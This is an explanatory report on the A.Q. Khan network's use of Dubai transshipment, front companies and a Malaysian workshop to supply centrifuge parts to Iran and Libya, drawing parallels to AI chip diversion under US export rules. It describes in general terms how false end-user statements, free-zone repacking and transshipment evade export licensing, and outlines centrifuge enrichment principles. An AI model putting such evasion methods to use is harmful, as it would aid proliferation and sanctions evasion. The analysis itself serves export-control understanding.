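# Dubai Transshipment and Front Companies in the A.Q. Khan Supply Chain, and What They Show About AI Chip Diversion

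## Centrifuges, AI chips and export licences

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of engineers, traders and manufacturing firms that sold uranium enrichment equipment from the late 1980s until 2003. Its customers were Iran, Libya and, according to Khan's later confession, North Korea. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had first assembled the network to buy parts for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The network hired workshops in several countries to fill its largest order, from Libya. Much of what they made passed through trading companies in Dubai, which repacked it and sent it on.

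In export control, diversion means that a good reaches a user or country other than the one declared. Since 2022, officials have had reason to apply the term to AI chips as well as centrifuge parts. The United States restricts sales to China of the processors that train and run AI models, and these limits have produced a black market, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). American authorities are investigating whether chips reached China through Singapore, and Singapore's authorities are looking into servers that went on to Malaysia. How much the Khan case can teach about the chip case depends on practical details such as what the goods look like, who has to ask permission to ship them, and which officials see which documents.

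### What a centrifuge plant needs

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a lighter kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and bomb designers want a share of around 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a fast-spinning cylinder called the rotor. The spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, and the machine draws off the two portions separately.

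A single pass through a centrifuge hardly changes the mixture, because the two kinds of uranium hexafluoride molecule differ in mass by less than one per cent. Each rotor also holds only a small amount of gas. A plant therefore connects its centrifuges in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next and many machines work side by side within a stage.

Albright and Hinderstein, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that 500 centrifuges of the older Pakistani model, the P1, could make about a quarter of the material for one bomb in a year, so one bomb a year would take some 2,000 machines. The later model, the P2, has a rotor of stronger metal, spins faster and enriches more uranium per machine. (Libya called the two models L-1 and L-2.) The 10,000 P2s that Libya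 ordered would have supplied roughly ten bombs a year, or one for every thousand machines.

A P2 has roughly 100 different components, so 10,000 of them need about a million parts. Most of these would not draw a customs officer's attention, though the rotor might, because it requires unusual metal and very precise work. A centrifuge also needs a motor, a power supply, magnets and a number of stationary aluminium pieces, and the plant around it needs pumps, valves and pipework. Ordinary factories buy similar-looking items. Goods with both everyday and weapons-related uses are called dual-use goods. A workshop can make one such part in quantity without learning what it is for, and Albright and Hinderstein write that the network depended on manufacturers and suppliers who did not know what their goods were for.

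### Khan as buyer and seller

Khan learned the enrichment business as an employee of FDO, a Dutch laboratory that he joined in May 1972 and that did work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the European enrichment consortium (Laufer, 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo without clearance. In September 1974, four months after India tested a nuclear device, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch partner gave him documents on two German centrifuge designs to translate and left him alone with them for 16 days.

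Pakistan's purchases began before Khan went home. In August 1975, S.A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for inverters, the devices that control centrifuge motors. Khan left for Pakistan in December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The contacts may have mattered as much as the blueprints. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) explain in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that Pakistan's industry was weak and could not have developed centrifuges without extensive foreign help. By July 1976 Khan had his own laboratory, and in April 1978 his plant at Kahuta enriched uranium for the first time. The Dutch had soon grown suspicious of him, but Laufer reports that American intelligence officials twice talked them out of arresting him so they could keep watching him.

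In the mid-1980s Khan began to export as well as import. He reportedly started ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services, which saw him as a buyer, apparently missed the change. Pakistan was also replacing its P1 centrifuges with P2s, which left him with old machines and parts to dispose of. His existing supply channels could carry goods out as well as in.

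Iran became his first major customer in 1987. It received drawings and sample machines, followed in the 1990s by P1s that Pakistan had retired. In 1997 Libya bought 20 assembled P1s and parts for 200 more. It later placed the order for 10,000 P2s, which Albright and Hinderstein date to the late 1990s and Laufer to September 2000. The evidence on North Korea is much thinner. Khan travelled there at least 13 times, and American suspicions centred on a barter of enrichment technology for missiles, but nobody has published a reliable account of what changed hands or when. North Korea at first denied having a centrifuge programme, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a plant. Iraq turned Khan's representative away in 1990 because its officials suspected a sting, and Egypt and Syria reportedly received offers too.

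Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, received a pardon, and was placed under house arrest. He maintained that he had acted without his government's knowledge, but Albright and Hinderstein note that many experts doubt this.

A few of Khan's associates appear repeatedly in the record. Several of the descriptions below are based on a Malaysian police report or on suspicions that investigators held in 2004 and 2005.

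- B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman living in Dubai, was the chief organiser and "money man" of the sales to Iran and Libya, in Albright and Hinderstein's account.
- Peter Griffin, a Briton, set up Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai in June 2000, which Laufer describes as a front company for the network, meaning a firm that buys or receives goods in its own name to hide the real buyer.
- The Tinners were a Swiss family: investigators reportedly suspected the father, Friedrich, of a key part in the network, and the Malaysian police named his son Urs as the alleged overseer of centrifuge-part production at a Malaysian factory.
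- Gotthard Lerch, a German who had worked for the vacuum-equipment maker Leybold Heraeus, allegedly tried to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya from South Africa.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good to a particular buyer for a stated use. Most goods don't need one. Those that do are listed on a control list, which sets technical thresholds for each item, and the exporter first checks its own product against the list. The main suppliers of nuclear goods agree on common lists in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary body of states. Each member writes these lists into its own law and polices its own firms, but some members enforce the rules more actively than others. Khan's network found suppliers both inside and outside the group's member states.

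When a product is on the list, the exporter applies to a licensing office. A central document in the application is the end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the product, where and for what. It is usually called an end-user certificate when an authority requires or issues it. The end user, the buyer and the consignee (the firm named on the shipping papers as the receiver) can all be different. Licensing officials check these names against their records and can ask an intelligence service or an embassy for its view. Customs officers at the port compare the cargo with the licence, mostly by checking documents. Some governments later send an official abroad to check whether the goods are where they should be, but no government can do this for more than a fraction of shipments.

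Export control lists do not cover all useful equipment. Libya ordered from the network a complete workshop for making centrifuge parts, and much of the machinery came from or through Spain and Italy. Albright and Hinderstein observe that this machinery was not necessarily on the nuclear dual-use list but was good enough for the job. For such cases many governments have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted good when the exporter knows of a forbidden use or officials have told it of one. An exporter who believes a buyer's harmless explanation has no reason to apply, so the licensing office never hears of the sale. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes the same two triggers, knowledge and official notice, in the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres, although that rule applies to goods already on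 the list.

### One shipment, from maker to final user

Suppose a European firm makes frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors in textile mills and centrifuge plants. A trading company in Dubai orders fifty. This model is on the control list, so the maker applies for a licence, and the trading company supplies an end-user statement naming an oil-services firm in the Emirates.

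The licensing office has the technical description, the names and the signed statement, which is more information than anyone else will have. But from a desk in Europe it cannot tell whether the oil-services firm wants fifty converters or even knows about them. Once it grants the licence, it learns nothing more unless it arranges a visit. Customs officers at the port of departure find that the fifty converters and the consignee in Dubai match a valid licence, and they lose track of the goods when the ship sails.

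In Dubai the container goes into a free zone, an area beside the port where firms can store and repack goods with few duties and checks. The officials there have a cargo manifest, but not the European licence or the end-user statement. They have no duty to collect, and the converters are not entering the local market. The trading company then repacks the converters and invoices a customer in a third country, so the paperwork shows a new shipment from a Dubai seller, with no reference to the first. The free zone's officials cannot follow the shipment after it leaves the quay. The crates then pass through customs in the destination country, whose government ordered them.

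Goods can be diverted along this route even when every office does its job honestly, because the papers each office sees are consistent. The parts for Libya travelled in much the same way. Albright and Hinderstein report that workshops sent the finished items to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, and that someone there repackaged them for Libya.

Manufacturers can lose track of their goods as well. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company at the centre of the AI chip trade, conceded to a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as placing the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. His account is convenient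 for a manufacturer but also plausible, since each resale puts another set of invoices between the maker and the user.

The converters went through Dubai by transshipment, meaning they passed through the United Arab Emirates without entering its customs territory. If the trading company had imported them first and then sent them out, that would have been re-export. Re-export leaves an import declaration and an export declaration in the hub's files, which an investigator can compare. Transshipment may leave little more than the manifest. A state that controls exports of both domestic and imported goods may also have no rule, or a much weaker one, for cargo that is only passing through.

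The United States applies its export rules to certain goods wherever they are, including when they are shipped from one foreign country to another, which the rules call a "reexport". A Singaporean company that sends a restricted computer to China therefore needs an American licence, even if no American takes part in the sale. Whether American officials find out about an unlicensed shipment depends heavily on the exporter's records and on whether authorities in the transshipment hub are willing to look.

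### AI chips and the American rules

An AI chip is a processor that does thousands of calculations at once, which suits it to training and running AI models. Most restricted chips are shipped inside AI servers, computers that each hold several of the chips (commonly eight) along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Nvidia designs chips, but other companies build many of the servers, so a chip often crosses a border inside another company's product. Data centre operators buy the servers in large numbers. The American export controls cover these servers as well as the chips.

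The US first restricted sales of Nvidia's high-end chips to China in August 2022. On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences within the US Commerce Department, introduced general controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. The October rule covered chips based partly on how fast they connected to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections. A year later the bureau replaced that test with one based on performance density, or computing power relative to chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.

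The October 2023 revision also extended licence requirements to destinations including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, after the bureau observed Chinese entities using third countries to obtain restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The requirement covered some 40 countries in all. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence anywhere in the world, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

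Singapore and Malaysia were not among those countries until the rule of November 2026 added them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Before that, a seller could generally ship AI servers to a Singaporean buyer without applying for an American licence, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent and there was no sign that the machines were going on to China. For the fifty converters, a licensing office at least had a file and a signed statement to examine, but for a server bound for Singapore there was often no application, so no official had to consider the end user before the goods left.

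The Biden administration tried to bring such sales under licence in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for advanced chips, set allocations for particular countries, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it kept the older controls in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

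*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that in April 2025 the administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits, and reversed the decision three months later. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a considerably stronger Nvidia chip, and its rival, the AMD MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government.

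The regulation that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has been in force since 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications for certain chips case by case. Previously they applied a presumption of denial, refusing an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (roughly its trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) below 21,000, and must exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

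The exporter must also show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The receiving company must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Iran, Russia and North Korea. As of early December 2026, the position for controlled AI chips is as follows.

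| Transaction | How the bureau treats the licence application |
| --- | --- |
| Export from the United States to China, H200 class or weaker | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Export from the United States to China, stronger chips | Presumption of denial |
| Reexport to China from a third country, any of these chips | Presumption of denial |
| Export to a Chinese-owned company outside China | Presumption of denial |

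The third row is directly relevant to the hubs. An H200 can lawfully go from the United States to an approved buyer in China, but sending the same chip there from Singapore or Malaysia would require a licence, which the bureau refuses by default.

The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Approval did not guarantee delivery, because Beijing restricted imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters count cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, and gave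 no reason. This was the company's decision and did not change the licensing rule. Nvidia had also sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China, but the administration never granted it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

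## Dubai as a transfer point before the Libyan order

Traders had been moving nuclear goods through Dubai for about twenty years by the time Libya ordered its 10,000 P2s. Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, dates the city's role as Khan's main transfer point from the late 1970s, when Khan was still buying only for Pakistan. He also cites a 1980 report that Canadian equipment went to Pakistan through a Dubai firm, the Jassim General Trading Company. Traders who did not work for Khan used the route too, and one of its heaviest early users supplied India, the country Pakistan was arming against.

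### The port and the free zone

Dubai opened Port Rashid in 1972, a very large artificial harbour at Jebel Ali in 1979, and the Jebel Ali Free Zone in 1985. Companies in the zone were exempt from domestic capital and ownership requirements, import and export duties, and personal and corporate taxes, according to the *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons-related trade. Fujairah opened a similar zone in 1987, and Ajman and Umm Al Quwain did so in 1988.

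The ownership rule probably mattered more than the tax break to a trader with something to hide. A foreigner could wholly own a company in the zone, with no local partner to ask about the cargo. But the zone does not explain how the route began, since the Canadian equipment and several of the shipments below came before 1985. The gap in export law was older than the zone, and the United Arab Emirates had no law controlling exports and re-exports of strategic goods until August 2007. A Dubai firm that sent a licensed European instrument on to a third country might therefore break a promise to a European government without breaking an Emirati export rule.

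Dubai also had so much ordinary trade with Iran that an Iran-bound container was unremarkable. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, trade with Iran through Dubai's ports rose from 4.3 billion dirhams in 1997 to 12 billion in 2001. Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project wrote in *Nukes 'R' Us* (The New York Times, 2004) that they had documented 264 Iranian firms in the Jebel Ali zone. Most of these firms may well have dealt in harmless goods, and the number alone is not evidence of smuggling.

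### Heavy water for India and Argentina

The largest early shipment on record was 70 tons of heavy water, which Alfred Hempel, a West German exporter, sent from the Chinese company Sinochem to Dubai in 1982. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and is used in reactors, not centrifuges. It allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such a reactor produces plutonium, which can replace enriched uranium in a bomb. According to Milhollin and Motz, someone changed the shipping labels to disguise the transaction, and 60 tons then went to India and 10 to Argentina. They write that India's share let it use its power reactors to make plutonium for weapons.

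Hempel did the same in 1983 with 15 tons of heavy water from Norway and nearly 7 from the Soviet Union. The Wisconsin Project's *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* (2017) describes what was apparently this delivery flight. The plane left Luxembourg empty, took on the Norwegian water in Oslo and the Soviet water in Basel, stopped in Dubai and unloaded in Bombay. One Hempel company had bought the Soviet water, another arranged the transport, and a third, ORDA AG, took it over in Switzerland. While the crates were in West Germany and Switzerland, they counted as goods in transit.

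Someone also removed the Soviet markings in Switzerland, so the cargo was already disguised when the plane reached Dubai, which was only a stop on this journey. The Chinese water, by contrast, had Dubai as its stated destination and left there under different labels, much as the Libyan centrifuge parts would twenty years later.

More Soviet heavy water followed in 1985 and 1986. Milhollin and Motz give the amount as 12 tons and write that India used it to start Dhruva, a reactor devoted to making plutonium for bombs. Their group's chronology says only that the 6.8 tons Hempel sent in the summer of 1985 "could have been used" for that purpose. Dhruva was closed to international inspectors, so heavy water with a traceable supplier would have been awkward there.

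The evidence on Hempel is good for this trade, because the details come from German and Norwegian government audits. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, a committee looking into possible German export-control violations asked Milhollin whether Hempel's companies had broken national or international law. Hempel died in 1989 without a conviction, and nobody has linked these shipments to Khan.

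### Purchases for Pakistan

Three other early cases do lead to Pakistan, though the link to Khan himself is firmer in some than in others.

In 1983 a Dutchman, Henk Slebos, reportedly tried to export a high-speed oscilloscope without a licence to the Assaf Electrical Establishment, a company in the Emirates. High-speed oscilloscopes can capture very brief electrical signals, which makes them useful in weapons research as well as in ordinary laboratories. Slebos reportedly received a one-year prison sentence in 1985. The Wisconsin Project says the oscilloscope was believed to be bound for Pakistan but names no buyer there, so it was probably meant for Pakistan's nuclear programme and only possibly for Khan's laboratory.

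The 1985 case is closer to Khan's own work. Documents from Germany's customs investigation unit describe employees of the vacuum-equipment maker Leybold-Heraeus, Gotthard Lerch's former employer, making uranium enrichment components. The parts travelled to Dubai through Switzerland and France, and French investigators reportedly alleged that they were for Pakistan. If so, Khan was almost certainly the customer, because his laboratory worked on enrichment. He was reportedly over-ordering by then, however, so some purchases "for Pakistan" may have been meant for resale.

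The Wisconsin Project describes only one of the three, Abu Bakar Siddiqui, a British exporter of Pakistani origin, as an alleged procurement agent for Khan. He allegedly tried to ship special aluminium sheets to Dubai in January 1999. That May, British customs reportedly seized up to 20 tons of components, including high-grade aluminium, which had arrived from the United States and was allegedly about to leave for Dubai. In 2001 a British court convicted Siddiqui of illegally exporting strategic materials to Pakistan. By then Khan had been selling centrifuges for more than a decade, but he was still buying through Dubai.

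Suppliers to other governments also used Dubai. In March 1989, a firm owned by the Indian government reportedly shipped 60 tons of thionyl chloride, an ingredient of mustard gas, through Dubai to Iran. That May and June, Belgian suppliers reportedly sent Iraq 100 metric tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, in a grade suitable for centrifuges, also through Dubai. Much of what Khan's network needed there (shippers, warehouses, companies willing to act as consignee) was available to anybody.

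### The offer to Iran in 1987

The sale to Iran began with a meeting between Khan's associates and Iranian officials in a Dubai office during the Iran-Iraq war, according to Dawn's *Associates of Dr Khan met Iranians in '87* (2005), which relayed a Washington Post investigation. Arms Control Wonk (2005) gave the Post's list of those present: three Iranian officials, a Sri Lankan businessman named Mohamed Farouq, and a German, Heinz Mebus. Rediff identified Farouq as the uncle of B.S.A. Tahir, who later organised the network's shipments.

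The evidence for what they discussed is much better. In January 2005 Iran showed inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, a handwritten page describing an offer from a foreign intermediary. Goldschmidt (2005), in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt (GOV/OR.1119) (Excerpts)*, told the agency's board that the offer included a disassembled sample centrifuge, drawings and calculations for a complete plant, and materials for 2,000 machines. That many P1s could have enriched enough uranium for about one bomb a year. The page also mentioned equipment for converting uranium gas back into metal and casting it, which is necessary for a bomb core but not for ordinary power reactor fuel.

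Iran said it took very little of this. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) records that Iran acknowledged receiving some components of one or two disassembled centrifuges, with supporting drawings, and said it had bought other items on the list directly from other suppliers. Iran denied pursuing the casting equipment. But it had a document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, the shape of a bomb core's halves, and said the network had supplied the document without being asked.

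The decision to buy came from high in the Iranian government. Inspectors later obtained a letter of 28 February 1987 from the president of Iran's atomic energy organisation to the prime minister, who endorsed it on 5 March. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) reports that, after interviewing Iranian officials and members of the network, the agency found Iran's account of acquiring P1 technology in 1987 consistent with the other information it had. The agency had still not identified who wrote the offer. Its accounts of the offer do not specify where the two sides met, so the evidence for the Dubai office comes from the newspapers and their sources, including diplomats who complained to Dawn that Iran's versions of two Dubai meetings contained inconsistencies.

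Dubai was also part of an offer that Iraq turned down in 1990. An intermediary who claimed to represent Khan offered to sell Iraq a purchasing service as well as a nuclear weapon design. An Iraqi intelligence memo in Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* records a promise to obtain whatever Iraq needed from Western Europe through a company that Khan owned in Dubai.

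### The containers of 1994 and 1995

Tahir took over his family's Dubai company, SMB, after his father died in 1985, and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. There he got to know Khan and some of the European middlemen who supplied centrifuge parts. Malaysian police questioned him after the network's exposure and published his account in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004).

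Tahir said that his involvement began in 1994 or 1995, when Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He arranged their transshipment in Dubai onto a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. The Iranians paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams, delivered in two briefcases. Tahir said that the cash was kept in an apartment where Khan stayed when he visited Dubai.

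The details about the briefcases, the apartment, the price and the ownership of the ship all depend on Tahir's statements. Other accounts, including *Khan's Story* and Milhollin and Motz, repeat some of them, but *Khan's Story* takes them from the Malaysian police and the others appear to do the same. Tahir's date for his entry into the trade also needs some caution, because his uncle was reportedly at the 1987 meeting.

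His central claim, that centrifuges went from Khan through Dubai to Iran in the mid-1990s, has independent support. Iran gave the IAEA copies of shipping papers for two consignments in 1994 and 1995, according to Goldschmidt, although Mishra puts the number of shipments at four. Iran also told the agency that the components had waited in another country before delivery. In 2006 a senior Pakistani military official told reporters in Washington that Khan had ordered 200 P1s "out of Kahuta to Dubai" in 1995 and that they went on to Iran (Dawn, *'Centrifuges smuggled to Dubai'*, 2006). The official wanted to persuade his audience that Khan had acted without the state, but he had no evident reason to invent the Dubai stop.

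The IAEA found that Iran's information on deliveries and technical meetings after 1993 matched what some network members had said in interviews. The agency did not name those members, so Tahir may have been one of them. It could not confirm Iran's claim that the network approached an Iranian company first, in 1993. *Khan's Story* summarises Khan's own version, in which Iranian scientists complained to him in 1994 or 1995 that they were making no progress, and he then agreed to send parts.

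The IAEA reported in November 2005 that inspectors had also taken samples where Iran said the network had stored the components, and had found no trace of nuclear material. Centrifuges that had already enriched uranium in Pakistan might have left particles there, but ten years had passed and the machines may never have left their crates, so the result is only weak evidence against Tahir's account.

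The quantities are harder to reconcile. Iran spoke of components for 500 centrifuges, the Pakistani official of 200 machines, and Tahir only of two containers. Iran said it met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about poor parts and to get technical help. In 2007 it said that the network had handed over a full set of general P2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996 to make up for the poor quality, and key members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA. In 2005, however, Iran had maintained that the P2 never came up at the 1996 to 1999 meetings.

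It is still unclear whether Iran received any actual P2s. Tahir reportedly said Iran got three samples. The Pakistani official said three or four P2s had gone to Dubai and guessed that Iran might have received some, but admitted he had no evidence. In 2007 the IAEA had no credible procurement information that Iran had acquired P2s or their components during this period.

### Equipment that Libya ordered and Iran received

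Some of what Iran bought had been meant for another buyer. Libya told the IAEA in 2003 that its centrifuge purchases dated from 1995. Members of the network contradicted this in early 2007, and Libya then supplied a longer history, which appears in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Khan had offered enrichment technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, but Libya had declined because it lacked the people to run such a programme. At further meetings between late 1989 and January 1991, Libya agreed to buy P1 technology.

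Libya received some design documents and components in January 1991, but no complete centrifuges. In February it set up a scientific committee to evaluate the drawings. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and the Libyans said that this and other factors stopped the deal. Much of the equipment they had ordered "remained in storage in Dubai". Some retellings say it was kept in a warehouse, which is a reasonable guess, but the agency does not describe the building.

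Libya's first account left out a decade of contacts, as the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* points out, and Libya had few documents to offer for the early years. The IAEA therefore checked Libya's later account against shipping documents, letters from manufacturers, interviews with network members and statements by Iranian scientists who had seen and received some of the stored equipment. It judged the account "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement but knows of nothing credible against it. It reserves "consistent" for better-supported claims.

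The Iranian scientists are the most valuable witnesses here, because Iran had no obvious interest in supporting a Libyan story. Their evidence also fits the IAEA's November 2007 report on Iran, which found that Libya had originally ordered most of the items in the 1993 offer, but that the network delivered them to Iran between 1994 and 1996.

This is hard to reconcile with Tahir's two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan. Khan may have filled part of Libya's order with Pakistan's retired machines. It seems more likely that Iran received a mixture of unsold Libyan goods from the store in Dubai and P1s that left Kahuta in 1995.

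Either way, the episode shows better than the cash in briefcases why Dubai suited the network. If the Libyan order had gone directly from a supplier to Tripoli, the embargo would have left the supplier with equipment it could not deliver and might have had to explain. In Dubai, the goods could stay in storage for two or three years until a second customer appeared. No European licensing office had a reason to look at them again, and no UAE export law required permission for the new sale.

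### Did Dubai sell deniability?

In their New York Times article, Milhollin and Motz argue that Dubai offered companies and governments "automatic deniability". A manufacturer ships its goods to a trading company in Dubai, and its paperwork shows only that delivery. If the goods later turn up in a weapons programme, the manufacturer can truthfully say that it has no document showing a delivery there, and its government can say the same. Milhollin and Motz cite the Malaysian police, who had just defended a local factory by saying that its papers showed deliveries to Dubai and none to Libya. They expected Khan's European suppliers to offer the same excuse if they were found. They add that Dubai's customs agency was advertising that traders could send goods through the city "without any hassles".

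The argument fits Hempel well, since he moved about a hundred tons of heavy water and was never convicted. Slebos and Siddiqui both reportedly chose consignees in the Emirates, but courts still punished them because exporting a controlled good without a licence is an offence wherever the good ends up. A Dubai address protected a seller mainly when the good was not on a control list, or when the seller had obtained a licence with a plausible end-user statement. Even then, German exporters could less credibly claim ignorance after their government warned them in 1996 about Iranian procurement companies in Dubai.

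Other places offered the same service as Dubai. The Soviet heavy water had its markings removed in Switzerland, and the Leybold-Heraeus parts passed through Switzerland and France before they reached the Gulf. European governments had export laws and still let these goods through, so it seems unfair to put all the blame on the last port.

Milhollin and Motz wanted Washington to withhold aid and arms sales from countries that tolerated the trade, and wrote that Dubai should be treated like the smugglers it harboured unless it reformed. Their strongest evidence is a 2003 case. They say Emirati customs officials let 66 high-speed electrical switches, well suited to detonating nuclear weapons, go on to a Pakistani businessman despite American protests, which would mean the officials had been warned about the shipment.

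Dubai may have stopped a dangerous cargo in the summer of 1989. A West German firm had arranged for 257 tons of Indian thionyl chloride to go to Iran through a Dubai trading company. According to West German sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Poison Gas Cargo Barred*, Dubai officials inspected the ship, found six containers of the chemical and ordered it back to Bombay. The Wisconsin Project instead says the German firm cancelled the contract amid doubts about its legitimacy. If the newspaper's sources were right, Dubai could stop such a cargo eighteen years before the UAE had an export control law, so the lack of a law only partly explains why the switches went through.

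## The Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory in Shah Alam, an industrial town near Kuala Lumpur, made stationary aluminium parts for Libya's P2 centrifuges. Malaysian police defended the factory by pointing to its shipping papers. SCOPE's parent, Scomi Group, served the petroleum industry, and SCOPE also took orders for car parts and other precision work.

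Most of what the public knows about the factory comes from a report the Malaysian police published on 20 February 2004, three months after CIA and MI6 officers brought them the allegation. The police had questioned Tahir and SCOPE's staff and had seen the factory's records. They were also in an awkward position, because the prime minister who had ordered the investigation, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, was the father of Kamaluddin Abdullah. Kamaluddin owned Kaspadu, an investment company that was Scomi Group's biggest shareholder, according to Fox News' *Police*.

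### An order for oil and gas parts

According to the police, Tahir planned in 2001 to make centrifuge parts in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, a Turk who had once worked for Siemens. He then changed his mind, for reasons the police do not give, and brought SCOPE a business plan for making petroleum and gas components. The staff understood the customer was in Dubai. It made sense for an oil-services group to make metal fittings for a Gulf buyer, so the cover story needed no further explanation.

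The order was worth about RM13 million, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. SCOPE filled it in four shipments to Dubai trading firms between December 2002 and August 2003. The company had about 30 permanent staff, and the police stressed its small size. They called the order a one-off outside the company's core business and said that claims that Malaysia had shut one of the network's largest plants were exaggerated.

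The order may well have been minor for Scomi Group, but it probably was not for SCOPE. The news site Malaysiakini reported in *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark* that Scomi had set up SCOPE specifically for this venture. SCOPE's reported turnover for 2002 was about RM12 million, less than the value of this contract. According to the police report, SCOPE's predecessor, Prisma Wibawa, had no production facility at first, and the workshop dates from 2001.

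The police found a brief note dated 10 March 2001, allegedly signed by Peter Griffin, the Briton behind Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai. Griffin had prepared a feasibility study recommending machinery for the workshop, and one of the models matched a machine that SCOPE later installed. Tahir told the police that he recommended Urs Tinner as technical consultant after Griffin proved unsuitable.

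The police report cites factory records showing that SCOPE made 14 types of component, but a later passage, which argues that SCOPE could not have built a centrifuge, gives the number as 12. The company also gave the number as 14, according to the Taipei Times, so 14 is probably right. That would be about one in seven of the P2's components.

### The consultant and his drawings

Tinner became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant in April 2002. He imported and set up the machines and advised the staff on making the parts. Employees told the police that he always took back the drawing once a component was finished and said he was protecting trade secrets. Many of them also said he erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer.

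He left in October 2003, allegedly taking his personnel file and the hard disk from the computer he had used. The police concluded that he wanted to leave no trace and to keep the staff from getting the drawings. He left behind a hand-operated Swiss lathe, a 1948 model that nobody at the factory had ever used.

The staff had little reason at the time to find his habits suspicious. Workshops that machine parts to a customer's drawings often have to return the drawings, and customers worry about copies being made. SCOPE also made these parts without assembling them, according to the police.

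SCOPE's employees had an interest in describing Tinner as secretive, since his secrecy was their best defence. His family said in a statement quoted by Fox News that he had stopped working for SCOPE because it had not paid his consultancy fees for several months. That may be true, but it would not explain why he took the hard disk. He also left in the same month that Italian authorities seized SCOPE's parts from a ship bound for Libya. He was a CIA source at some point, so he may have had more than one motive for keeping the drawings.

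### Three hundred tonnes of aluminium

SCOPE bought its aluminium from Bikar Metal in Singapore, a subsidiary of a German supplier. According to the police, it received 300 tonnes in two grades, as round bars and tubes to be cut into shape. Neither grade was a controlled item, and the police said the staff were not concerned when Tinner recommended the purchase.

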